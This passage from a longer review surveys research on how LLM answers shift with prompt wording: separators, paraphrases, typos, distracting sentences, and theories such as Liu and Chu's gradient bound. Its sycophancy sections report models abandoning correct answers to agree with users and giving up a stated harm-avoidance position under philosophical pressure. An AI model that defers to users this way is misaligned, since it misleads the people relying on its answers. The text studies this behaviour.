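Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, changed even less. They tried 30 punctuation marks and other symbols as the separator between the solved examples in a prompt, and left everything else alone. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, the gap between the best and worst separator was 18.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29.4 for Gemma-2-9B. By choosing the separator, the researchers could put any of the three in first place. (The abstract gives the effect as "±23%", but these figures are the full distance from worst to best.)

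Larger models were no less sensitive. On a test of common-sense questions, the gap was 40 points for the 70-billion-parameter Llama and 29.1 points for the 8-billion-parameter version. The largest gap on MMLU came from GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model in 2024, which scored 78.6% with "@" between the examples and 33.0% with "?".

GPT-4o's gap depends heavily on one separator, the question mark. Its results across all 30 separators averaged 69.3%, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points, and the question mark accounts for more than half of the variance. Without it, the standard deviation would be a little under 6. The question mark may not be neutral, since "Answer: B?" can look like doubt about the answer. But six points is still a lot for a change of punctuation, and "#" and "&" were among the separators that hurt the open models.

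Su and colleagues also found a simple fix, which is to tell the model in the prompt which character separates the examples. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's MMLU score by 14.2%. If the prompt didn't name the separator, a line break or an exclamation mark worked well. Most people would use a line break anyway, so an ordinary user would probably see less variation than the headline figures show.

Other separators seem to matter much less. *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance* (2026) reports no notable difference between commas, semicolons and vertical bars as separators between list items. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) tested multiple-choice questions about images. With commas between the options, Google's Gemma-3 scored between 76.6% and 78.1% whether the option labels were capital letters, small letters, numbers or Roman numerals, and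 whichever of four kinds of punctuation followed them. Separators between examples may matter more because an odd character there can make it unclear where one solved case ends and the next begins, whereas a model that misreads a comma in a list still has the rest of the prompt intact. However, none of these studies tested both kinds of separator on the same models.

### Rewording the instruction

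*State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the largest experiments on wording. It covered 39 tasks, 20 models and 6.5 million test instances, each consisting of one question put to one model under one instruction. GPT-3.5 paraphrased the instructions, and the researchers removed paraphrases that did not describe the task correctly (about one in ten for one group of tasks and one in six for another), which left around 200 instructions per task. The main test used 16 open models from 2023 or earlier, and a small additional test used OpenAI models.

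The researchers wanted to know whether different wordings would rank the models in the same order. They measured this with Kendall's $W$. Suppose $m$ wordings each rank $n$ models. Add up the ranks that each model receives, take the difference between each model's sum and the average sum, square these differences, and call their total $S$. Then

$$W = \frac{12\,S}{m^2\, n\,(n^2 - 1)}.$$

$W$ is 1 if all wordings give the same ranking and 0 if every model's ranks add up to the same sum. For example, two wordings might rank three models 1, 2, 3 and 1, 3, 2. The models' rank sums are 2, 5 and 5, and their average is 4, so $S = 4 + 1 + 1 = 6$ and $W = 12 \times 6 / (4 \times 24) = 0.75$. If the second ranking were 3, 2, 1, all the sums would be 4 and $W$ would be 0.

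On ten simple language tasks, such as writing a word that does not contain a given letter, $W$ was between 0.27 and 0.54. On 15 harder reasoning tasks, it was between 0.63 and 0.87. Testing with a single wording therefore shows fairly reliably which models are best at the reasoning tasks, but not at the language tasks.

The paper's most striking examples are extreme cases. In one, a model called T0pp ranks first of 11 under one wording and ninth under another. That task had around 175 wordings, which make about 15,000 possible pairs, and the researchers chose this pair because its rankings disagreed the most. They also tested each wording on only 100 questions, so chance alone would change some of the rankings. Chance does not explain everything, however, since the differences between wordings were statistically significant for 21 of the 25 tasks.

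Changing "excludes" to "lacks" in an instruction lowered the performance of one version of Google's Flan-T5 by 28% on average and raised a larger version's by 46%. As with the order of examples, neither wording was better for both models, and a prompt designer could not have predicted the effect from the meaning of the words.

Collections of paraphrases can overstate sensitivity if some of the paraphrases change the question. Razavi, Soltangheis and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, rewrote 11,469 factual questions nine times each. Llama 3.1 correctly named Wayne Knight as the actor who played Newman in the comedy *Seinfeld*, but it clearly failed when the question began "What is the name of the American actor who played Newman", answering "Jerry Seinfeld co-star". Another question, about the city where the Blue and White Niles meet, became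 one about the "geographical location", and the model answered "Sudan's confluence" instead of Khartoum. That answer is clumsy, but the new question no longer asks for a city.

### Newer models: stable averages, changing answers

Recent reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, can have very stable average scores across prompts. Ku (2026) gave eight of them 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*. One prompt asked for the answer, another told the model to act as an expert instructor and follow a given method, and a third demanded a single letter. GPT-5 scored 98.8, 98.6 and 98.6% on the three prompts, and Claude Opus 4 scored 97.9, 98.0 and 97.8%.

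Models that get nearly everything right have little room to vary, but two small models in the same study scored only around 60%, and their averages still moved by no more than 1.5 points between prompts. One of them had seemed highly sensitive on a shorter test of 77 questions, with scores of 53.2%, 59.7% and 70.1%. The difference was statistically significant but disappeared on the larger set, so anyone who had run only the short test might have reported a 17-point effect of prompting.

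Individual answers can change even when averages stay stable, and *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) counts such changes. The study used Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to label work tasks by how exposed they are to automation, then repeated this for 1,000 tasks with three rewordings of the instructions that kept all definitions and thresholds. The new labels agreed with the original on whether a task was exposed in 88.7, 87.0 and 84.3% of cases, so this classification changed for roughly one task in nine to one in six.

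Some of these changes could be run-to-run variation, which the comparison does not measure separately, but that is unlikely to explain all of them. On a finer scale of exposure, each rewording came within one level of the original for 96 to 98% of tasks, while all three rewordings were within one level of one another for 99.8%. Random variation would affect all four versions equally, so it would not make the original differ more from the rewordings than they differ from one another. The wording is the most likely cause, although something else about the original run may also have been different.

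Rewording the material a model must reason about can also lower a recent model's average accuracy. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), models answered questions about which objects were in front of or behind others. Shuffling the statements changed the accuracy of GPT models by at most 1.4 points. Rewriting them fully, including in converse form, lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy by a further 9.1 points and GPT-5's by a further 11.2. "A is in front of B" and "B is behind A" mean the same, but a text that mixes the two forms is harder to follow, for people as well, so part of the drop may reflect a harder problem.

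### When misleading instructions work

Some early models also responded too little to changes that should have mattered. Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?*, wrote more than 30 templates for the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Some gave sensible instructions ("Are we justified in saying that"). A mildly misleading template asked whether the second sentence was a paraphrase of the first, and an extremely misleading one asked whether the text was sports news. Others put an irrelevant remark about cooking with bonito flakes between the two sentences.

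Models learned the task as quickly with an irrelevant remark as with a proper instruction. GPT-3, with 16 solved examples in its prompt, did about as well with misleading instructions as with good ones. The choice of answer words, such as "yes" and "no", affected performance much more than the meaning of the instruction did.

The solved examples help explain this. In most of the experiments, the researchers trained the model on up to 256 examples written in the template being tested, so it could learn the task from them and ignore the instruction. A person might also ignore the instruction "sports news?" after seeing it on 16 questions whose answers clearly depended on something else. The results without examples are harder to justify. The 3-billion-parameter version of T0, a model trained to follow instructions, performed about equally well with good and misleading instructions.

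Even so, each of these models did better with proper instructions than with at least one of the two misleading kinds. T0++, which had the most training on instructions, performed differently with each kind of template when given no examples, but it still did surprisingly well with some of the misleading ones.

Webson and Pavlick's results are compatible with those of Mizrahi and colleagues. A model that relies more on the surface features of a prompt than on its meaning can respond to a change from "excludes" to "lacks" but not to a change of task. Newer models seem to have improved on this. In the 2026 experiment by Haase and colleagues, adding a new instruction made the models' ideas more original, while a rewording or a few typos made little difference.

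### Typing errors

Typos make a difference on tasks with a single correct answer, at least when there are many of them. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered one word in ten by replacing a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard ("expkains"), swapping two adjacent letters ("meltde"), or inserting fillers such as "um". The four tasks were yes/no questions about a passage, common-sense questions about the physical world, choosing the best continuation of a text, and school mathematics problems.

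Fillers had almost no effect on the four open models tested most thoroughly. Qwen3.5-9B solved 84.5% of the mathematics problems in their original form and 84.0% with fillers, but only 70.6% with keyboard slips and 56.9% with swapped letters. Fillers also make a prompt longer, so the extra length did not cause the larger drops in accuracy. Mistyped words break into unusual tokens, and Zhu and colleagues found that this best predicted whether a correct answer became wrong.

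They also tested GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, the latter with its reasoning switched off and on. The table gives average accuracy over the four tasks.

| Accuracy (%) | Original text | Keyboard slips | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 without reasoning | 90.8 | 81.5 | 85.8 |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 90.5 | 75.8 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 79.8 | 81.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.9 | 73.2 | 70.2 |

GPT-5.4 lost 9.3 points to keyboard slips without reasoning and 14.7 with it. Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes the problem worse. That may be so, but they tested the OpenAI models on only 100 items per task. If we treat all the answers as independent, the 5.4-point difference between the two losses has a margin of error of about seven points. Their data do show that reasoning did not remove the effect. This is surprising, since one might expect a model that reasons before it answers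 to notice a misspelling and correct it.

Correcting the text first did not reliably help either. For Llama-3.1-8B, an ordinary spell-checker recovered some of the accuracy lost to keyboard slips, but it lowered accuracy further when letters were swapped, because it often produced a real but wrong word. When the model itself corrected the input, it sometimes rewrote the passage that the question was about.

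Some of these errors change the meaning of the problem. If a swap turns "15 apples" into "51 apples", the correct answer changes, and a model that gives the new answer is marked wrong. This probably explains a good part of the drop in mathematics scores. Among problems that the open models had solved in their original form, 77% of the answers became wrong when a swap altered a number, compared with 33% when it did not. Altered numbers matter much less when the task is to choose the best continuation of a text, but GPT-5.4 with reasoning still fell from 86% to 63% on that task under keyboard slips.

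## Irrelevant or suggestive sentences added to a prompt

An added sentence, unlike a typing error, leaves the original problem intact. It may be irrelevant, like a fact about somebody's neighbour, or suggestive, like the user's own guess at the answer. A model should react to the added text only if it carries evidence. A sensible reader would ignore the fact about the neighbour but might give the guess some weight.

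### An unneeded sentence in an arithmetic problem

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, took 100 school arithmetic problems and inserted one unneeded sentence into each, in many versions. In one problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, Claire will turn 20 in two years, and the model has to work out Jessica's age. The extra sentence concerns Claire's father, who was three times as old as Jessica twenty years ago. The answer is 24 with or without him. (He does not bear close inspection, since he would have been 14 when Claire was born.)

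When shown one worked example, OpenAI's Codex solved 95.0% of the original problems but only 72.4% of the versions with an extra sentence. In one problem, Maria buys an $8 bar of soap every two months, while her neighbour buys shampoo every ten months. Under one prompting method, the model mixed up the two intervals and calculated Maria's yearly spending on soap as $960 instead of $48.

The researchers tried about 40 versions of each of the 100 problems, and Codex solved every version of only six. This is a strict test, because a model with a 95% chance of solving each version, independently of the others, would solve all 40 only 13% of the time.

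The fall from 95.0% probably also overstates the harm a little. The researchers had picked problems that at least one of their prompting methods could solve, and a set chosen that way would lose some accuracy under almost any change. Comparing different kinds of added sentence avoids this difficulty. Codex's accuracy was 80.7% when the added sentence was off topic and 63.1% when it was on topic, so it made more errors when the sentence seemed relevant.

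Those results came from older models, but newer models show the same effect. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, generated artificial problems so that they could control the distracting material exactly, and found that it affected both the models' choice of steps and their arithmetic. *BanglaMATH* (2025), which used school problems in Bangla, reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 lost about 20% in accuracy when two irrelevant details were added.

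### Reasoning models

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) found that extra reasoning made little difference to Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini on Shi and colleagues' own problems. Gema's team then wrote questions with a trivial answer and more tempting distractions. In one, the user has a board game and a video game, and the model has to calculate how many games the user has. The distractions include a 13% probability that the games are imported and a friend's doubt that the user has more than 38 games.

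Claude Opus 4 answered 2 when it did not reason. With a large reasoning budget, it considered 2 more than once, but then treated the percentages as relevant, multiplied 13 by 2 and answered 26. Over 2,500 questions of this kind, its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85 and 90% as its reasoning grew longer, while the accuracy of OpenAI's o3 was steadier.

When DeepSeek R1 answered each question five times with five distractions added, accuracy was about 70% for the shortest answers and 30% for the longest. This cannot show that length caused the errors, because whatever caused them may also have made the answers longer. The result for Claude is stronger evidence, since it also appeared when the researchers set the reasoning budget.

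The irrelevant numbers in these questions look relevant because people who set maths questions usually include numbers for a reason. An exam candidate might also suspect a trick, though few would answer 26. When Gema and colleagues used remarks about philosophy or cognitive biases instead, accuracy fell by at most two points.

Recent models also perform fairly well on logic problems that contain irrelevant rules, though not uniformly. The table shows results from *QMFOL* (2026), which tested models on 576 problems at each level of distraction.

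| Accuracy (%) | No irrelevant rules | 20 irrelevant rules |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7 | 98.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.1 | 96.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.9 | 76.6 |

A control test in the same paper indicated that most of the decline came from the content of the rules and little from the extra length. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) added up to 128 irrelevant rules to a deduction of only four steps. Several open models made no errors, including some without special reasoning training, while the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 fell to 65% accuracy with 64 rules. Training a model to reason evidently does not guarantee that it will ignore irrelevant rules.

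*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) reports larger drops after adding three kinds of distracting text to tasks from 11 datasets. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score fell from 77.8 with no added text to 70.8 with a random document, 62.5 with an unrelated chat and 48.0 with a text written to resemble the question. The last condition doesn't test only the effect of irrelevance, because a convincing but useless document could also mislead a person.

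The largest drop, which the abstract gives as "up to 80%" in state-of-the-art models, comes from a small model with eight billion parameters. Lee and colleagues averaged scores using the harmonic mean, which a single very low score can drag down, and this model scored 0.8 on one dataset. With an ordinary mean, its drop would be about 45%.

### Nonsense words and individual answers

In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put about 21,000 characters of invented words, made from random letters, in front of each question. This text could hardly contain evidence about the answer. On four datasets, average accuracy changed by at most 0.9 points for GPT-5.5 and 2.1 points for GPT-5.4, both with reasoning switched off.

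Individual questions moved much more, in both directions. The researchers asked each question 20 times without nonsense and 20 times with it, using ten different nonsense texts. If $\Delta_i$ is the change in accuracy on question $i$, and there are $N$ questions, they define instability as

$$\mathcal{I} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lvert \Delta_i \rvert.$$

If half of the questions gained ten points and the other half lost ten, the average change would be zero and the instability would be ten points. Some instability would appear even if the nonsense had no effect, because answers vary from run to run. The researchers estimated that amount from the answers given without the nonsense and subtracted it. The table shows the results on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the multiple-choice test MMLU.

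| Percentage points | Average change | Instability | Average loss on the worst-hit tenth of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| Mistral Large 3 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

Reading the questions would not have revealed which ones were vulnerable. Changes in one model were, on average, uncorrelated with changes in another, and questions that judges flagged as ambiguous were no more likely to be affected. Adding even ten tokens of nonsense had some effect. Asking GPT-4.1 to reason step by step cut its instability from 4.3 to 1.3 points and its loss on the worst-hit tenth from 19.7 to 6.4.

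### Added text that does carry evidence

Some text that looks irrelevant is useful. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) gives an example in which Llama 3.1 8B completes "In Argentina, people speak the language of". The model's top continuations included "love" and "football". When the prompt first stated that Russian is the main language of Russia, the top continuations shifted to "Spanish". The added sentence contains no facts about Argentina, but it shows what sort of answer the user wants, and a person would use it in the same way.

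Other added text looks like evidence but is false. In *Measuring Epistemic Resilience of LLMs Under Misleading Medical Context* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 83.1% of medical questions correctly in their original form, but only 32.6% when the most effective type of misleading context was added. More reasoning lowered Gemini's accuracy on the misleading versions to 29.9%, although it made GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 slightly harder to mislead. A doctor who knows better should reject an authoritative medical statement that a layperson would probably believe, because the right reaction depends on how the reader's knowledge compares with the reliability of the text. A grader who sees an earlier grader's score faces the same difficulty.

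### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to move towards an opinion that the user has stated. Some movement is reasonable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a question has two possible answers and a model gives A a probability of 60%. The user, who is right about such questions 70% of the time, says the answer is B. By Bayes' rule, the odds on A become

$$\frac{0.60}{0.40} \times \frac{0.30}{0.70} \approx 0.64,$$

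which is a probability of 39%, so the model should switch to B. If it had started at 95%, the same remark would only lower its probability for A to 89%, and it should keep its answer.

*Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) tested 14 open models on about 42,600 factual questions, adding a correct user opinion, an incorrect one or none. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models abandoned 19.5% of the answers they had got right without an opinion. When the user suggested the right answer, they corrected 52.8% of their mistakes. Counting only how often models moved towards the user's opinion would not have separated the new errors from the corrections.

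The models also abandoned 4.5% of their right answers when the user's opinion was correct. Agreement gives no reason to change a right answer, and repeated runs gave practically identical results, so this figure suggests how much any added sentence disturbs the answers.

The models deferred to users more often on questions they were less likely to answer correctly, which is consistent with Bayes' rule. For geography, they abandoned 43% of their right answers on the hardest questions and 11% on the easiest. They also gave little weight to users who said they were unsure. It is harder to defend the finding that "I am an expert in this area" had almost the same effect as "I am not an expert".

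The strongest framing was "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" When X was a wrong answer, this framing cut accuracy by 29 points, to 28%. Seo and colleagues point out that it may also change the task, because the question could be read as a request to repeat what "we" think.

Even one word at the end of a question can affect a model's answer. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) asked 106 models yes-or-no questions about 20 personal decisions, such as whether to name a cat Luna or Willow. Each question appeared in a neutral form, as a statement ending in "right?", and as a statement ending in "maybe?". Parikh tested both options of every decision so that a model's preference for Luna, for example, would cancel out.

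| Average agreement (%) | Neutral question | "…, right?" | "…, maybe?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is Luna the better choice?" | 48 | 41 | 68 |
| The same, with both names listed first | 31 | 29 | 59 |
| "Should I go with Luna?" | 71 | 54 | 75 |

Models agreed more with the hesitant user than with the confident one under all three wordings. This may be partly because "maybe" can turn the statement into a claim that Luna *might* be better, which is easy to accept about either name.

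Compared with the neutral question, "right?" lowered agreement by 7 points under the first wording of that question, 1 under the second and 17 under the third. The measured effect therefore depends on how the neutral question is worded, so a sycophancy score is itself sensitive to the prompt. The newer models that resisted "right?" still responded to the user's wishes. When the user said "I've settled on Luna" before asking the neutral question, agreement rose by 24 points on average and increased in 105 of the 106 models. That may be reasonable for a cat's name, since the owner's preference is most of what there is to know, but the preference is weaker evidence in a choice between job offers, which was also among the decisions tested.

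### Giving way to an argument

For *Beyond Social Pressure*, Au and Noronha (2026) wrote 90 prompts that challenge a position by attacking the possibility of knowledge, values, authority or a stable self. In one example, the model first considers whether a commitment to avoiding harm is reasonable. The pressured version cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett's theory of consciousness to argue that such commitments are stories constructed after the fact, and asks whether this changes the model's position. GPT-4o then compared the two answers.

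| Share of the 90 prompts (%) | Gave way at least partly | Gave way fully |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Super 120B | 23.3 | 10.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 28.9 | 2.2 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, medium reasoning | 36.7 | 1.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 45.6 | 2.2 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 55.6 | 5.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 61.1 | 6.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 68.9 | 6.7 |
| Ministral 8B | 86.7 | 12.2 |

The first column is hard to interpret because the scoring treats added hedging as a sign of giving way. Arguments offer reasons, though sometimes poor ones, and a thoughtful person might concede a point to Dennett without abandoning their position. The scoring would count such a concession against the model. Full reversals were much rarer.

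Whether a model gave way also depended on how the researchers phrased the pressure. They wrote two paraphrases of each prompt and tested four of the models on them. All three versions led to the same outcome, holding or giving way, for 57% to 65% of the prompts, so at least one phrasing reversed the result for more than a third of them. If the outcomes had been independent draws at each model's overall rate of giving way, all three would have matched for about 32% to 46% of the prompts, so the content of the argument also mattered.

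Not all of that is an effect of wording. Each prompt was run only once, and the judge, GPT-4o, agreed with a human annotator on whether the model held or gave way in just 78% of the cases they both scored. Some of the apparent reversals must be the judge's errors.

### Emotional and hypothetical framing

A user can also describe the same situation in a more leading way. Huang, Fu and Ren (2026), in *SyPS*, gave nine open models personal dilemmas and doubtful opinions, each written in eight versions. The models often became more affirming when the user asked for reassurance or expressed distress, and tended to become less affirming when told to judge independently. A distressed user may need a gentler reply, but their distress isn't evidence that they were in the right.

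The sensitivity score is the share of pairs of versions in which one reply is sycophantic and the other is not. If $m$ of the eight replies are sycophantic, the score is $m(8-m)/28$. Because one of the eight versions includes an instruction to judge independently, the score can favor a more sycophantic model. A model that follows this instruction but flatters the user in the other seven versions scores 0.25, while one that ignores it and flatters the user in all eight scores 0, the best possible result for stability.

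In July 2026, participants in a short training programme tested a much wider range of changes on 14 models, using 26 variations of each prompt that ran from typos to changes of tone and framing. The tests covered honesty, persuasion and sycophancy. Most variations had no consistent effect across models and tests. The main exception was presenting a request as hypothetical, which raised sycophancy. The increase was larger in less capable models, though a few weak Llama models largely account for that trend.

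The project took five days and used only seven base prompts, three of them for sycophancy. The participants ran each base prompt 20 times and each variation four times, so they could compare the effect of wording with run-to-run variation. On the sycophancy test, nearly all the models changed more between wordings than between repeats, though the direction of the change sometimes differed between models. But 26 variations on three tests make 78 comparisons, of which about four would look significant at the usual 5% level by chance. Three prompts are also too few to show that the result for hypothetical requests would hold for other prompts. A hypothetical request also differs somewhat from a direct one, since someone who asks whether a plan would work in theory may not intend to carry it out.

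## Why prompts with the same meaning produce different answers

Whether a rewording changes an answer depends partly on how close the choice was to begin with. Suppose a model has to choose between two answers, A and B, and gives A a probability of $p$. The log-odds of A are

$$\ell = \log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The log-odds of answer A over answer B are zero when the two answers are equally likely and positive when A is more likely. At temperature 1, they equal A's score minus B's.

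Suppose a rewording moves the log-odds by 0.4 towards B. In a borderline case where they started at 0.2, the probability of A falls from 0.55 to 0.45, and a program that takes the more probable answer switches to B. If they started at 4, the same shift only lowers the probability of A from 0.98 to 0.97, and the answer stays the same.

Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, found this pattern in six open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Removing apostrophes or accents from French questions, or adding typing errors, lowered overall accuracy by less than two points. They then sorted the questions each model had originally got right into four groups by the gap in probability between the model's top two answers. In all six models, the group with the smallest gaps had the highest share of answers that became wrong. In one example, Qwen3-14B correctly divided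 30,000 by 10 twice when some accents were missing, but picked a different answer when one more was missing.

A model can assign nearly equal probabilities to rival answers. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) gives an example in which two rival answers with nearly identical wording had log probabilities of −8.2 and −8.1. If these were the only options, their probabilities would be about 48% and 52%.

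A case can be borderline for a model without looking borderline to a person. This may be why, in Zhang, Koyejo and Yang's experiment, a question's ambiguity did not predict whether nonsense words would affect it.

When a choice is close, chance can change the answer as well as wording. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) used GPT-4.1 as an LLM judge, a model that scores or compares other models' outputs, to compare two models' answers to 500 prompts. Rerunning the judge with the same instructions changed the outcome (win, tie or loss) for 43.4% of the prompts that had been exact ties, but for only about 5% of those with the clearest winners. New judging criteria also mainly changed the close verdicts. A small margin is therefore a sign that an answer may flip, but it doesn't show what caused a flip.

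A long answer involves many token choices, so at least one is likely to be a near tie between tokens. Suppose a rewording has a one-in-a-thousand chance of changing each token, independently of the others. A 300-token answer then has a 26% chance of at least one change, and the text after that change may also differ. This helps explain why the full text of an answer changes much more easily than a single-letter answer or a mark.

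Recency bias and common-token bias partly explain why rewording a prompt changes the scores, but researchers have also proposed more general explanations.

### How likely the wording is

McCoy and colleagues argued in *Embers of Autoregression* that a model trained to predict text will respond to how likely a text is, even when only its meaning should matter. They asked GPT-4 to decode sentences encoded by shifting each letter 13 places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% correctly when the original was an ordinary sentence but only 13% when it was an improbable string of words, although the rule is equally simple in both cases. It also did worse with less common versions of the cipher. It correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" with a shift of 13, which is popular on Internet forums, but with a shift of 12 it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse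 yet."

Their explanation uses Bayes' rule. Finding the most probable output for a given input is the same as finding the output that maximises

$$P(\text{input} \mid \text{output}) \, P(\text{output}).$$

For a cipher, only one output fits the input, so the second factor should make no difference. But a model estimates the first factor imperfectly, so several outputs still seem possible, and the second factor then makes the model more likely to choose the more ordinary sentence.

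The same rule shows how a wording $w$ can influence a choice between answers A and B:

$$\log \frac{P(A \mid w)}{P(B \mid w)} = \log \frac{P(w \mid A)}{P(w \mid B)} + \log \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}.$$

The overall frequency of $w$ has cancelled out, so for a perfect predictor the effect of a wording, however rare, would depend only on whether it is more typical of texts that go on to say A or B. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "Is it true?" is equally common before "yes" and "no", but "Is it really true?" is 1.5 times as common before "no". Adding "really" then lowers the log-odds of "yes" by $\log 1.5$, or about 0.4, which is enough to flip the answer in the borderline case above. This shift is correct as a prediction about text, but it doesn't help a user who added "really" only for emphasis.

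Real models are not perfect predictors, so rare wordings can also cause errors because the model has learned less about them. The evidence for this is weaker. When GPT-4 was asked to encode sentences in the cipher, it got 21% of the ordinary ones right and 11% of the improbable ones. On three other tasks, including reversing the order of words, the probability of the input had no significant effect. It had a large effect when the researchers asked for the birthdays of public figures, with 99% correct for the most frequently mentioned people and 23% for the least. But those errors come from missing knowledge, and rewording the question would probably not fix them.

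McCoy and colleagues also tested wording directly by asking GPT-4 to multiply two three-digit numbers. It answered correctly 46% of the time when the numbers were written in digits, 39% in lower-case words, 35% in capitals and 17% in alternating capitals ("tWo HuNdReD"). Only the drop for alternating capitals was statistically significant.

In another test, the models had to multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32. They did better when the prompt mentioned that this converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, presumably because most examples of this calculation in the training text are about temperature. But they also did better than with the plain prompt when it began with "In this task, you must return an answer based on an input," which adds no information. Perhaps that sentence makes the prompt resemble others the models have seen, but without a separate measure of the prompt's likelihood, one could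 say that about any wording that worked.

These experiments show that wording caused the differences, because the researchers changed it and kept the calculations the same. But likelihood may not be the reason, since changes such as alternating capitals also break words into unusual tokens, which could affect the answers.

*Adam's Law* (2026) measures how frequent a wording is. More frequent wordings gave better translations in all but one of the groups compared, and the exception had only 21 samples. Frequency was only weakly related to the complexity of the text, so complexity probably isn't the whole explanation. The link between frequency and translation quality is still a correlation, and frequent wordings may also be clearer or more natural.

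Output probability also affected o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, report that its accuracy at decoding the cipher ranged from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable. On rare versions of tasks, o1 did much better than earlier models. Current models are far more capable than o1, so these percentages are mainly of historical interest.

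### Liu and Chu's bound

Liu and Chu tried to explain prompt sensitivity by what happens inside a model. Each layer produces a list of numbers called a hidden state, $h$. They treat the rest of the model as a function that turns $h$ into $\log \pi(y \mid h)$, the log probability of a particular next token $y$, usually the correct answer. Two prompts with the same meaning produce two hidden states, $h_0$ and $h_1$, which differ by $\Delta h = h_1 - h_0$.

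For a small difference, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

$$\Delta \log \pi \approx \nabla_h \log \pi(y \mid h_0)^{\top} \Delta h.$$

The gradient $\nabla_h \log \pi$ contains one number for each entry of $h$, which gives the rate at which the log probability changes with that entry. Multiplying each rate by the change in its entry and adding up the results gives the approximate total change. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this total can be no larger than the length of the gradient times the length of $\Delta h$:

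$$\lvert \Delta \log \pi \rvert \le \lVert \nabla_h \log \pi(y \mid h_0) \rVert \cdot \lVert \Delta h \rVert.$$

Liu and Chu found that the right-hand side was not close to zero, so the bound does not force the two prompts to give the answer nearly the same probability. In Llama3.2-3B, the distance $\lVert \Delta h \rVert$ between prompts with the same meaning grew from near 0 in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. The gradient shrank, but not enough to compensate, and the bound rose across the layers of all 11 models. In most comparisons, typing errors moved the hidden state farthest, followed by stray spaces and capitals, then paraphrases.

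They contrast this with an image classifier, which brought pictures of the same kind of object closer together through most of its layers. In their view, language models are sensitive because they don't cluster prompts with the same meaning this way.

The argument has a gap, because a large bound allows a large difference but does not guarantee one. The first-order change is the bound multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the gradient and $\Delta h$, so it depends on direction as well as distance, just as walking 70 metres along the side of a hill may gain no height while walking straight up it does. If the gradient has length 0.1 and the distance is 70, the bound is 7. But in a space of 3,000 dimensions, two unrelated directions typically have a cosine of about 0.018, which would make the first-order change only about 0.13.

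It is also unclear why the growth across layers should matter. Each pair of prompts has only one difference in output, so if the bound held at every layer, the smallest bound would limit that difference and the larger ones at later layers would not limit it further.

The bound may not hold, because a first-order approximation is only reliable over short distances. Liu and Chu justify the approximation by assuming that prompts with similar meanings have similar hidden states, but then report that these states end up far apart. They acknowledge that the approximation may introduce errors.

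A distance of 70 is also hard to interpret by itself. For the image classifier, the researchers first scaled every vector to length 1, so no two could be more than 2 apart. They evidently didn't do this for the language models. If hidden states get longer from layer to layer, as they usually do in such models, the distance between them will grow even if the angle stays the same. This problem affects the bound less, because longer vectors tend to come with smaller gradients.

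Finally, the log probability of the correct answer can change a lot without changing which answer is most likely. One of the 12 templates ends with "Answer:", while another ends with the last option, after which a model might well begin with a word such as "The" instead of a letter. Suppose B is correct, and the probabilities of B and C are 0.60 and 0.20 under the first template and 0.06 and 0.02 under the second. The log probability of B has fallen by 2.3, but B is still three times as likely as C. This may also be part of why, in most of the models, the template explained more of the variation in scores than the question did.

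### Forcing the distance to zero

Liu and Chu supported the theory with an experiment. They ran a model on one prompt, replaced its hidden state at a chosen layer with the one from a prompt with the same meaning, and then ran the remaining layers. This set $\lVert \Delta h \rVert$ to zero at that layer. The table shows the results for Qwen1.5-4B on school science questions.

| Layer where the replacement took place | Average difference in log probability |
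|---|---|
| No replacement | 2.49 |
| One quarter of the way through | 1.66 |
| Halfway | 1.06 |
| Three quarters of the way through | 0.73 |

A difference of 2.49 means one prompt made the correct answer about 12 times as probable as the other did. After the latest replacement, it was about twice as probable. The difference shrank in all 11 models.

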